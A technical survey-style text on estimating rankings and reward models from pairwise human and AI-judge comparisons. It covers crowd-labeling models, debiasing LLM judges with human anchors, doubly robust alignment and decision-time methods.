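There are results on both sides of the question. Pilliat and colleagues disproved a similar conjecture about experts who answer questions. In that problem, a better expert is at least as likely to answer each question correctly, but the questions have no order. When there are as many questions as experts, the best possible rate for ordering the experts is the same n^(−5/6). Under strong transitivity, a win matrix also has ordered columns. Their algorithm doesn't use that half of the structure, and a better algorithm would have to.

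Graf, Carpentier and Verzelen (2024), in *Optimal level set estimation for non-parametric tournament and crowdsourcing problems*, found no computational barrier for the simpler task of separating pairs whose win probability is clearly above some threshold from pairs where it is clearly below. Their fast algorithm makes about as few mistakes as any method. A developer who only wants to know which match-ups the stronger chatbot wins at least 70% of the time would therefore lose little accuracy by using it. Their result also implies that a barrier can exist only for matrices whose probabilities vary on many different scales.

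Evidence for a barrier comes from the related problem of placing items along a line when only nearby items resemble each other. Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2025), in *Computational barriers for permutation-based problems, and cumulants of weakly dependent random variables*, studied methods that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which many researchers believe are as powerful as any fast algorithm for problems of this kind. With 10,000 items, each resembling those within 1,000 places, these methods need a resemblance of about 0.1 relative to the noise, while about 0.03 would be enough with unlimited computation, ignoring logarithmic factors. This supports the general idea that unknown orders make computation hard, but strong transitivity is a different structure.

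### An unknown curve for a growing list

The single-index model assumes more than strong transitivity but less than a known curve. Each item has one quality score, and all comparisons share an unknown curve. Song and colleagues published a kernel estimator for this case in March 2026. It applies to a growing list and relies on the wide-ranging continuous feature mentioned earlier.

Call this feature X and set its weight to 1. Let v₀ be the rest of the reward difference, including the two items' qualities. If raters made no errors, the first item would win exactly when X is above −v₀. Someone who looked only at the sign of X would predict the winner wrongly when X lies between −v₀ and 0, an interval of length |v₀|. The estimator turns this into an adjusted label,

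(y − 1{X > 0}) / g(X),

where y is the rater's label, 1{X > 0} is 1 if X is positive and 0 otherwise, and g(X) is the density of X given the other features. Dividing by the density turns the share of wrong predictions into the length of the interval, with the sign of v₀. Noise moves the point where the winner changes, but if its mean is zero, the adjusted label still averages v₀. Ordinary least squares on the adjusted labels then gives the qualities, so the method never has to estimate the noise curve.

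The error in each estimated quality shrinks like n^(−1/2) as the list grows, because every item meets n opponents. In simulations with normal noise and one comparison per pair, the standard deviation of the error was about 0.35 with 51 items and 0.28 with 101. The information formula for a known normal curve gives about 0.29 and 0.21. The estimator therefore needs roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many comparisons as the best method that uses the known curve to reach the same accuracy.

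Song and colleagues also compared their method's bias with that of a Bradley-Terry fit. When the noise followed the standard logistic curve, the Bradley-Terry fit usually had the smaller bias. For the strongest item they list, its bias was 0.01, compared with −0.07 for their method. With three other kinds of noise, the Bradley-Terry bias for that item rose to between 0.17 and 0.22, while their method's stayed below 0.02.

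This comparison exaggerates the danger of a wrong curve. One of the three other kinds of noise was also logistic, but less spread out, and it gave a Bradley-Terry bias of 0.21. This bias arose because Song and colleagues fixed the weight of X at 1, so the fit could not adjust to the smaller spread. An ordinary fit would estimate that weight and get the relative qualities right for this noise.

The estimator has practical limits too. It needs a bandwidth to estimate the density g, and its running time grows as n⁴, so doubling the length of the list makes it take about 16 times as long. On a chatbot leaderboard, response length could serve as X only if its effect on raters kept growing linearly with length.

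### Why the cube-root cost doesn't apply

This is consistent with the cube-root rate for maximum score, because ranking a list by scores is a different problem. An item's score is its average probability of winning, and each comparison with a random opponent is a direct observation of that score. After m comparisons, the item's share of wins has a standard error of at most 1/(2√m), regardless of the form of the raters' noise. The weights b in a reward model can't be observed directly, and under the median restriction only close calls can locate them precisely.

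Ranking items by their average win rate can give the wrong order if we assume only that the majority prefers the better item in each pair. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C. But A's average is 57.5% and B's is 67.5%, so counting wins puts B first, and more data makes that result more certain. Strong transitivity rules this example out because it would require A to beat C at least 90% of the time.

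Developers who accept only the median restriction can still find the majority order by comparing A and B directly. About 600 comparisons are enough for 95% confidence, and the chance of error falls exponentially as they add more. The cube-root rate doesn't appear here either, because the closest pair on a fixed list has a fixed margin.

An item's score also depends on which other items are on the list. If the developers remove C, A moves into first place, although no rater has changed their mind about A or B.

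## What does it cost to let raters and AI judges differ in unknown ways?

A model that lets human raters differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty requires at most a logarithmic factor more labels, provided that several raters answer each question and none of them does worse than guessing. AI judges often fail that condition because they tend to make the same mistakes. Developers can instead treat each judge's bias as an unknown function, but they need human comparisons to set the scale of the scores. Beyond some point, more AI labels hardly improve the estimates.

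For human raters, each question is a pair of responses, and the right answer is the better of the two. There are n raters and d questions, and each rater answers each question with probability p, so a question gets np labels on average. The goal is to find the right answer to each question, not to learn a reward function.

### One accuracy per rater

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) studied errors in patient records, where nobody knows the patient's true answer. In the two-answer version of their model, rater i is right with the same probability q_i on every question, and raters make their errors independently.

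We can work out these accuracies from how often the raters agree. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. If all three do better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. Dawid and Skene's algorithm alternates between estimating the right answers from the current accuracies and re-estimating the accuracies from those answers. Each vote then gets a weight of log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the rater's accuracy, so A outvotes B and C combined.

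The method estimates accuracy incorrectly when some questions are harder than others. Suppose three equally able raters are always right on the easy half of the questions and guess on the hard half. They are right 75% of the time, and any two of them agree 75% of the time. In the Dawid-Skene model, 75% agreement implies 85% accuracy, so the method's estimate is too high.

Using one average accuracy for each rater can also give raters the wrong weights. Suppose everyone on a panel of 100 is right 90% of the time on easy questions, but on hard ones only ten experts stay that accurate and the other 90 guess. Even if the method gets everyone's average accuracy right (90% for the experts and 70% for the rest), it counts the guesses on hard questions as votes from raters who are right 70% of the time. The weighted vote is then wrong on about 2.6% of hard questions, compared with 0.1% if only the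 experts voted.

### Assuming only an order

Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, let each rater i have a different accuracy Q_ij on each question j. They assume that no accuracy is below one half and that the raters have an unknown order of ability, so that a better rater is at least as accurate as a worse one on every question. The questions also have an unknown order of difficulty, which is the same for every rater. This resembles strong stochastic transitivity for items, but with separate orders for the rows and columns of the table of accuracies.

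If nobody can answer a question, every method will get it wrong half the time, which makes it hard to tell good methods from bad ones. Shah and colleagues therefore weight each mistake by how much the raters know about the question:

error = (1/d) · Σ_j 1{answer j is wrong} · (1/n) · Σ_i (2Q_ij − 1)².

A mistake counts as 0.64 if all raters are right 90% of the time on that question, 0.04 if they are right 60% of the time, and 0 if they all guess.

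They proved that, when there are at least as many questions as raters, the best possible worst-case error is between order 1/(np) and order log²(d)/(np). The lower bound holds even within the Dawid-Skene model and even for a developer who knows every accuracy in the table. Developers who drop the assumption of one accuracy per rater therefore need at most log²(d) times as many labels, up to a constant. That factor is about 48 for 1,000 questions, but the actual increase may be smaller because the two bounds differ.

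The lower bound comes from a panel in which only about 1/p raters know anything. With 1,000 raters and p = 0.05, 20 raters are informed. On average, a question gets 50 labels, one of them from an informed rater, but 36% of questions get no label from an informed rater. Knowing who is informed doesn't help with those questions. The upper bound is close to the lower bound because not knowing the orders adds little error, as with a list of items.

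With one label per question, np = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, because the weighted error can't exceed 1 anyway. These results help only developers who send each pair to several raters.

### A fast method and its limits

The upper bound comes from a least-squares fit over all orders and answer keys, and nobody knows how to compute that fit quickly. Shah and colleagues also designed a fast method, OBI-WAN, which looks for a group of good raters and takes their majority vote.

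The method first orders the raters by how strongly their answers agree with everyone else's, using the leading eigenvector of the table of agreements. It then looks for the cut-off k at which the top k raters lean clearly to one side on the most questions. If k is too small, the vote leaves out good raters, and if k is too large, the vote includes raters who guess. To avoid using the same labels twice, the method splits the questions into two halves and uses the order from one half to answer the other.

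OBI-WAN is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, if each question has a single difficulty h_j that moves every rater's accuracy the same fraction of the way towards the 50% expected from guessing. At h_j = 0.5, a rater with 90% accuracy drops to 70%, and one with 70% accuracy drops to 60%. Agreement between two raters depends on the product of their abilities, so the eigenvector ranks the raters correctly. The Dawid-Skene model is the special case where all h_j are zero.

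For the full permutation model, OBI-WAN's error guarantee is only of order log(d)/√(np). Ignoring logarithms, with 100 labels per question it guarantees an error of at most 0.1, while the slow method guarantees at most 0.01. OBI-WAN would need 10,000 labels per question to match that. Shah and colleagues left open whether a fast method can do better.

The problem is still partly open when developers know the right answers, as they would on a screening test. Carpentier and Verzelen report that fast algorithms can estimate the whole table of accuracies as well as possible if the order of the questions is known, but that no known fast algorithm can if the orders of the raters and the questions are both unknown. Developers who only want to assign raters to suitable questions can use the fast threshold method by Graf and colleagues, which works for raters and questions as well as for match-ups.

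In simulations, OBI-WAN did much better than Spectral-EM, an established method for the Dawid-Skene model, when only √n of the n raters knew anything. It did worse than older methods when labels were very sparse or when there were fewer than about 200 raters and questions. Many annotation teams, and all realistic panels of AI judges, have fewer raters than that.

### What the weighting hides

A small weighted error doesn't mean that most hard questions have the right answer. One of the simulations generalises the example of the ten experts, with √n experts among n raters. As n grows, the weight of a hard question shrinks like 1/√n, because experts make up a smaller share of the panel. The weighted error of a simple majority vote therefore falls towards zero, even though the vote still gets about 21% of the hard questions wrong. OBI-WAN's weighted error fell at the same rate. Spectral-EM's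 stayed constant, which means it was getting easy questions wrong too.

A subtle security flaw that only a few raters can spot has almost no weight in this error, which matters if the hard questions are the important ones.

Assuming that no accuracy is below one half is stricter than the median restriction, because it applies to every rater separately. Shah and colleagues defend this assumption with studies in which crowd workers did no worse than random guessing. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because reversing every correct answer and replacing each accuracy Q_ij with 1 − Q_ij gives the same labels.

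OBI-WAN tolerates some raters who are usually wrong, provided each rater has one accuracy for all questions and the good raters sufficiently outweigh the bad ones. But the theory doesn't cover a question that misleads most of the panel, such as one about a confident answer with a well-hidden error. Specialists don't fit the model either. If a chemist is better on chemistry and a lawyer on law, no single order of ability holds across all questions.

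### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use language models as judges because their labels are cheap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models, released by seven developers in 2024 and 2025, on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

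All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If each had at least a 50% chance of being right on every question and made its errors independently, as the permutation model assumes, this should happen on two questions at most. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. A test on pairwise preferences gave a similar result, about 2.0 votes for nine judges.

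Weighting the votes by accuracy or with the Dawid-Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the right answers. Looking for disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all the judges share because, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, vote entropy is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong. Developers need some human labels to detect these errors.

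### Anchoring the judges to human comparisons

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, use human comparisons of old chatbots to correct AI judgements of a new one that no human has rated yet. They call their method ANCHOR. It assumes that human comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a score θ_i for each chatbot i. Judge m prefers chatbot i's response to chatbot j's with probability

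F(c_m(θ_i − θ_j) + g_m(x_i) − g_m(x_j)),

where F is the logistic curve, c_m is the judge's sensitivity to differences that humans care about, and x_i describes the response, for example its length and formatting. The bias function g_m can have any sufficiently smooth shape, and each judge has its own. So the method trusts the noise curve but not the judges' tastes.

The estimation has three steps:

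1. Human comparisons of the old chatbots give their scores θ.
2. With those scores fixed, each judge's comparisons of the old chatbots give its sensitivity and bias function. This fails if the features explain the score differences completely, for instance if better chatbots always wrote proportionally longer responses.
3. The judges compare the new chatbot with the old ones. Removing each judge's bias and allowing for its sensitivity gives the new score. The new chatbot's responses must have features within the range the judges have already covered.

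A final correction removes the first-order effect of errors in the earlier estimates, much as orthogonalization does for an unknown noise curve.

AI labels alone can't determine the scale of the scores. If all scores double and every AI judge's sensitivity halves, the probability of every AI judgement stays the same. Human judgements would change, because a chatbot that wins 73% of human comparisons would win 88% if its lead in score doubled. Zhou and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, human comparisons of just one pair of chatbots with different scores are enough to identify everything else.

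The model needs so few human labels only because it makes the strong assumption that judges differ from humans only in sensitivity and in ways the measured features capture. A judge that favours chatbots from its own developer for other reasons would violate this assumption.

### When more AI labels stop helping

Zhou and colleagues derive the efficiency bound for the new score, or for its lead over an old chatbot. With n_H human labels and N_J AI labels, the lowest possible variance is of order

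S²/n_H + R²/N_J,

where S measures how much the target changes when all the scores are rescaled and R measures its dependence on everything else. ANCHOR reaches the bound. More AI labels reduce only the second term, so the human labels set a floor under the error. Not knowing the bias functions makes each AI label less informative, but it doesn't raise the floor.

Human labels on old chatbots can be used to calibrate an AI judge, which can then rate a new chatbot. Suppose there are two old chatbots, A and B, a new one, C, and one AI judge with no bias. Humans prefer A to B 73% of the time, a lead of 1 in log-odds. The judge prefers A to B 88% of the time, a lead of 2, and C to B 73% of the time, a lead of 1. The judge is therefore twice as sensitive as humans, so C's lead over B on the human scale is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. Humans would prefer C to B about 62% of the time.

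If half of the AI labels compare A with B and the other half compare C with B, the usual large-sample formula gives this estimate a variance of about 1.27/n_H + 3.73/N_J. The last column of the table shows the error if C and B were tied instead.

| Human labels | AI labels | Standard error of C's lead of 0.5 | Standard error if C and B are tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.045 |
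| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.041 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | 0.036 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.014 |

Once there are 10,000 AI labels, adding 1,000 more human labels improves the estimate of C's lead more than adding any number of AI labels. If a human label costs 100 times as much as an AI label, the cheapest mix has about 17 AI labels for each human one.

The human labels don't matter for a tie because an error in the scale is proportional to the lead. If the scale is 10% too large, a lead of 0.5 becomes 0.55, but a lead of zero stays zero. AI labels can therefore keep improving the ranking of nearly tied chatbots, while estimates of a large lead's size depend on human labels.

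AI labels still save a lot of human work. Without the AI judge, reaching a standard error of 0.041 would take about 2,600 human comparisons between C and B, and another 2,600 or so for each similar new chatbot. The 1,000 human labels in the example don't involve C, so developers can reuse them for each new chatbot.

### What the experiments found

Zhou and colleagues tested the theoretical floor on variance in a simulation with 1,000 human labels and between 1,000 and 16,000 AI labels. As the number of AI labels grew, the variance due to them fell substantially, while the variance due to human labels hardly changed. Even with 16,000 AI labels, the total variance was above the floor.

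They also tested ANCHOR on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The data included 23,284 human comparisons and about 188,000 AI ones. They treated each of 20 chatbots in turn as new and hid its human comparisons. ANCHOR's typical error in the new chatbot's score was 0.182, compared with 0.287 for a single Bradley-Terry model fitted to human and AI labels together. Its ranking of the new chatbot was off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the best competing method.

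Its error bars were less reliable. Intervals that should have contained the human score 95% of the time did so for only 14 of the 20 chatbots. Part of the shortfall may come from the human scores, which are also estimates. Zhou and colleagues also assumed linear bias functions in this test, which may have been too simple. The theory allows any bias function that is smooth enough, which with the 12 features used here means more than six derivatives when human and AI labels grow in proportion.

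ANCHOR needs no human labels for the new chatbot because it assumes that each judge's sensitivity and bias carry over from the old chatbots. Kohli describes a result by Dorner and co-authors in which the savings are much smaller. If the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

Another risk is treating a feature people value as bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for response length. It helped on a benchmark where length was unrelated to quality. But on a set of summaries where people scored longer ones higher, the judge found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it. ANCHOR could make a similar mistake because its model of human preferences doesn't include length. If people like longer answers, it may underrate a new chatbot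 that writes them. A modest number of human comparisons involving the new chatbot would help detect this.

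## What other information can replace a noise model?

Developers who distrust the noise curve can instead use several raters' votes on the same pair, the probability with which a known model wrote each response, or the time raters took to decide. Collecting several votes requires extra labels, especially when the two responses are nearly tied. The other two need no extra labels, but using the probabilities requires trust in the record of how the responses were generated, and using decision times requires trust in a theory of how people decide.

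### Asking several raters about the same pair

If enough independent raters judge a pair of responses, their votes show which one most raters prefer, even without a formula for how raters err. The number of votes needed is of order 1/g², where g is the gap between the majority's share and one half.

Suppose developers want the vote to be right 95% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer the better response, g is 0.20 and 15 votes are enough. If only 55% do, g is 0.05 and developers need about 270 votes. (Hoeffding's inequality gave about 600 for this case because it is a conservative bound.) Developers don't know g in advance, so they would keep collecting votes until one response has a clear lead, and give up on pairs that stay close.

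Maximum score doesn't estimate the weights b more accurately from repeated votes than from the same number of votes on different pairs. In large samples, five votes on each of 2,000 pairs give about the same error as one vote on each of 10,000 pairs, provided developers use every vote. If they keep only the majority winner for each pair, the error is about 12% larger, because a 3–2 result then counts as much as a 5–0 result.

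Repeated votes on a pair measure how strongly raters agree about it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to give larger reward differences to pairs with more agreement, using MultiPref, a dataset with four human labels per pair. The resulting model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on the RewardBench 2 benchmark than a Bradley-Terry model, and matched it with about 30% fewer pairs. But each of those pairs had four labels, so we can't tell from this result whether four labels on one pair are more useful than one label on each of four pairs.

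### Improving a policy with votes alone

Votes can also train a policy directly, without a reward model. In *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Without Reward Inference*, Zhang and Ying (2025) nudge the policy's parameters in a random direction and ask several raters to compare the results of the old and nudged versions. They convert the vote share into a reward difference by inverting a known noise curve. Under the logistic curve, for example, a 73% share means a difference of 1.

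Their later algorithm, from *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025), doesn't use the noise curve and needs only the winner of the vote. The parameters move in the direction of the nudge if the nudged version wins, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The noise curve can have any smooth, symmetric shape that rises everywhere.

The steps improve the policy on average because if a small nudge lowers the reward, the opposite nudge would raise it. However, most of each step is wasted. With d parameters, a random nudge has a length of about √d, but the part of it along the direction of steepest improvement has an average length of only 0.8. The policies in the main experiments had about 6,000 parameters, so the whole nudge had a length of about 77.

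Zhang and Ying proved a bound on the gradient, which measures how much a small change could still improve the policy. After T rounds with N votes each, its average size is at most of order

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

up to logarithms. H is the number of steps in a run, and F′(0) is the slope of the noise curve at a tie. Halving the first term takes 4 times as many rounds, and halving the second takes 16 times as many votes per round, so halving both takes 64 times as many votes. Even a gradient of zero means only that no small change helps, so a much better policy may still exist.

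The last term, ε_D, which Zhang and Ying call distinguishability, is there because the majority can prefer the worse policy. ε_D is roughly the lead in average reward that a policy needs before votes reliably favour it, when each vote compares D responses from one policy with D from the other.

Suppose the old policy always writes responses worth 1. The nudged policy writes a response worth 2 in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, it has a one-in-five chance of writing a response worth 5 and otherwise writes one worth 0. Its average reward is 1.2, but it beats the old policy only 36% of the time. Raters who never make a mistake would therefore vote for the old policy, and more votes would only make that result more certain.

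The votes don't record how much better one response is than another, which is also why a bare majority can't identify the best policy for a flexible reward model. Comparing larger batches of responses restores some of that information. If raters compare the average quality of four responses from each policy, the nudged policy wins 57% of the time. ε_D shrinks like H/√D, but people can't reliably average the quality of a hundred responses.

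Less decisive raters can help here. In examples like this one, raters who never err favour the worse policy whenever the better one leads by less than 0.375, while logistic raters do so only when the lead is below 0.277. If the noise curve is a straight line over the whole range of rewards, the better policy always gets more than half the votes on average.

Zhang and Ying tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. In each of 1,000 rounds, 101 simulated raters compared one run of the old policy with one of the nudged policy, for 101,000 votes in total. The raters' choice probabilities followed either a logistic curve or a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The other methods always assumed a logistic curve.

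| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic raters | HalfCheetah, linear raters | Hopper, logistic raters | Hopper, linear raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the vote only | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Vote share and logistic curve | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |

The numbers are average final rewards over 50 repetitions. Using the vote share did slightly better when the assumed curve was right and clearly worse when it was wrong. But the linear raters were less decisive near ties, by a third for HalfCheetah and a fifth for Hopper, so noisier votes may explain part of the drop. The robots also behave almost deterministically, which makes the distinguishability problem mild. Zhang and Ying leave tests on language models and with real raters to future work.

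### Knowing how the responses were generated

Developers who sample responses from their own model can compute π₀, its probability of giving each response. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to protect against a wrong model of the raters. Its target is the new policy's win rate, the chance that raters prefer the policy's response to one from the original model. The win rate is defined even if the raters' preferences form cycles, but as the gambling example shows, a policy with a higher average reward can have a lower win rate.

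One way to estimate the win rate is to fit a preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, and use it to predict how the new policy's responses would fare. This fails if the preference model is wrong. Another is to reweight the existing labels. If the new policy writes some response 1.6 times as often as the original model, each win by that response counts 1.6 times. Reweighting needs no model of the raters, but it fails if the original model's response probabilities, π₀, are wrong.

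The doubly robust estimate starts with the preference model's prediction and adds a reweighted average of that model's errors on the actual labels. If the preference model is right, its errors average out to zero whatever the weights, and if it is wrong, the correction equals the prediction's error as long as the weights are right.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The original model writes each half the time, and the new policy writes A 80% of the time. Raters prefer A to B 80% of the time and choose at random between identical responses. The new policy's true win rate against the original model is then 59%. Now suppose the preference model wrongly gives A a 60% chance of beating B, or the developers wrongly believe that the original model writes A 60% of the time.

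| What is wrong | Preference model alone | Reweighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Preference model | 53% | 59% | 59% |
| Probabilities π₀ | 59% | 52% | 59% |
| Both | 53% | 52% | 57% |

In the last row, the preference model is 6 percentage points too low. With the wrong weights, the correction removes only 69% of that error, leaving 31% of 6 points, or about 1.8 points. The two errors multiply because the weights affect only the correction, and the correction is as large as the preference model's error.

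The same product appears in the guarantee for a trained policy. The policy's win rate falls short of the best available policy's by an amount of order n^(−1/2), plus the product of the two errors and a term for the penalty on drift. With 10,000 comparisons and errors of 0.1 each, the product is 0.01, the same as n^(−1/2). OSPO's error is also second-order, but it depends on the square of the error in the noise curve, so no second model can compensate if that curve is wrong.

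The method needs no extra labels, but the weights can make the existing ones less informative. Suppose half of the new policy's responses are of a kind that makes up 5% of the original model's. Labels on those responses get a weight of 10, and reweighting alone is then roughly as precise as an unweighted average with a fifth as many labels. Long texts make this worse. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the response's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. Xu and colleagues cap extreme weights to keep training stable, but this removes part of the correction and so weakens the protection against a wrong preference model.

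One test of the double protection used a small model that writes film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. The true win rate was 68.1%. Random numbers served as the wrong preference model, and the model before fine-tuning supplied the wrong probabilities. With both wrong, the error was large and hardly shrank beyond 800 comparisons. Getting either one right reduced the error substantially.

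In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, the probabilities came from a model trained on different data, so they were probably wrong. The doubly robust method still clearly beat both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training against a reward model. On dialogue, the version with a Bradley-Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons against PPO and roughly tied with DPO. GPT-4o-mini judged these comparisons, with no human labels to check its verdicts against.

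### Timing the raters

A single label shows which response won but not by how much. Decision time can help indicate the margin, because people usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which a rater gathers evidence until the total reaches +1, and picks the first response, or −1, and picks the second. The total drifts towards the better response at a speed equal to the reward difference v, with random noise on top.

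The chance of picking the first response is then 1/(1 + exp(−2v)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards in different units. The average decision time is tanh(v)/v, or 1 when v = 0. The last column below comes from their formulas for each method's variance when rewards are linear, assuming the reward difference is the same size in every comparison.

| Reward difference v | Raters who pick the better response | Average decision time | Comparisons that labels alone need to match one timed comparison |
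|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

When the reward difference v between two options rises from 2 to 3, the rate at which raters agree barely changes, but they decide about a third faster. For large v, the variance of an estimate from a logistic fit to the choices grows exponentially with v, while the variance of an estimate that also uses decision times grows only in proportion to v. Decision times therefore help most when one option is much better than the other, and add nothing when the two are equally good.

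The timing model contains the logistic curve, but the estimate doesn't have to rely on it. Let Y be 1 if the rater picks the first response and −1 otherwise, and let T be the decision time. The evidence at the moment of decision is Y, since the thresholds are at 1 and −1. Its average must also equal v times the average decision time, because the noise averages out. Therefore

v = (average of Y) / (average of T).

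This argument doesn't depend on the amount of noise, so the noise can differ between prompts. Suppose v = 1 on two prompts, but the noise has twice the variance on the second. Raters then pick the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second. A logistic fit would estimate the reward difference to be half as large on the second prompt. But with more noise, raters also reach a threshold sooner, so their average time falls from 0.76 to 0.46, and the formula gives v = 1 for both. Random answers also do little harm. If raters answer 10% of comparisons at random and take as long over them as over the others, every estimated difference shrinks by 10% and the relative weights stay correct.

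The formula does need the same threshold for every comparison. If raters are more careful on medical prompts and wait for twice as much evidence, the formula halves the reward differences on those prompts. It also needs decision times that exclude reading time. If reading adds 0.5 to every time in the table and developers forget to subtract it, a reward difference of 3 looks only twice as large as a difference of 1. Sawarni and colleagues treat reading time as known in their main analysis and report that small errors in it matter little. For long responses, though, reading could easily take longer than deciding.

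Developers usually see each pair once, so they have to estimate the average time from similar pairs. If they simply divide by an estimate that is 10% too high, the reward difference comes out 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues avoid most of this error with the loss

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²,

where t is the estimated average time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward difference and r is the final one. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in t and r₀. With t 10% too high and r₀ 10% too low, r is off by about 1%. They also allow developers to compute t from r₀ with the timing model's formula, but this brings the logistic curve back, because if the curve is wrong, both estimates are wrong.

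For linear rewards, this method reaches the usual n^(−1/2) rate. For more flexible rewards, its guarantee is about as good as it would be if the average times were known. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same timing model to adapt a reward model to new types of raters from a few examples, and proves that this is impossible in general with labels alone.

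### How much of the timing model is necessary?

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that much weaker assumptions about time can be enough. It assumes only that errors in perceived value average zero and that raters choose faster when they perceive a larger difference. Powell had pointed out that labels alone can't identify b if we assume only that errors average zero. With choice times, if at least as many raters have chosen response A as B by every time limit, A's average value must be at least as high as B's.

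In one of their examples, people choose between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and differ in how much they dislike risk. The sure payment wins 60% of the time, but people value the gamble slightly more on average because those who prefer it do so strongly. Under the timing assumption, the fastest fifth of choices would all be for the gamble, and the sure payment would take the lead only later. The test is then inconclusive, whereas a majority vote would wrongly favor the sure payment. But the test needs the whole distribution of times for a pair, so it also needs many labels per pair.

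Kaufmann and colleagues developed a version for pairs with one label each. They sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster ones larger reward differences. The method uses only the order, so it allows for some raters reading more slowly than others. In simulations, it needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry fit. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, so the method still relies partly on the logistic curve.

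The times didn't help on real data from MultiPref, where a reward model trained on the response times of 227 crowdworkers performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the times were misleading because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Sawarni and colleagues generated all their times from the timing model itself, even in a test with real images, so their results support the estimator but provide no evidence that raters behave as the timing model assumes.

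### Which assumption replaces which

The doubly robust method is the easiest of these to justify if developers generated the responses themselves, because they can check the probabilities it relies on. The timing formula is harder to check because nobody can observe a rater's threshold. None of the methods corrects a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for confident answers.

| Method | Assumption it drops | Assumption it makes instead | Cost in labels |
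|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Any noise curve | Raters err independently and most prefer the better response | About 1/g² per pair |
| Voting on a nudged policy | The shape of the curve | Raters can judge the average quality of a batch | Many votes in every round |
| Doubly robust estimate | A correct preference model | Known probabilities π₀, and a new policy that stays close to the original | None directly, but less precision as the policy drifts |
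| Dividing by decision time | The shape of the curve and equal noise on all prompts | The same threshold everywhere, and known reading time | Fewer labels if the timing model is right |
| Ranking by decision time | An exact timing formula | Each rater is faster when the difference is larger | 17% to 39% fewer in simulations, no saving on MultiPref |

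## At what number of comparisons does distrust pay?

Distrusting the noise curve improves accuracy once the bias it removes outweighs the sampling error it adds. If a wrong noise model tilts a logistic fit by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in the two-feature example, maximum score becomes more accurate than the logistic fit at about 12,600 comparisons. A robust method whose error shrinks at the ordinary rate, but which needs a third more data, overtakes the logistic fit at about 340. With a bias of 0.02 radians, the thresholds are 1.7 million and 8,500 comparisons. These biases are illustrative. Studies of real raters show that the standard models are wrong, but not how far the errors tilt a reward model.

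### How real raters depart from the models

In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) tested six restrictions on choice probabilities, and only two held up. They studied choices between gambles, using problems where people tend to switch to the riskier gamble when both gambles' chances of winning shrink by the same factor. Shah and colleagues quote Ballinger and Wilcox's conclusion that the data "soundly rejected" the usual parametric curves, while strong stochastic transitivity "usually survives scrutiny".

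Recent evidence on people who rate language model responses is mostly about consistency. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response both times in 68% of them. If a rater's errors on the two occasions are independent, each answer matches that rater's usual preference about 80% of the time. When the first answer was "slightly better", raters chose the same response again in only 17 of 29 comparisons, which guessing could easily produce. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where one response was rated "much better". That makes sense for a benchmark, but it discards the close comparisons that maximum score depends on.

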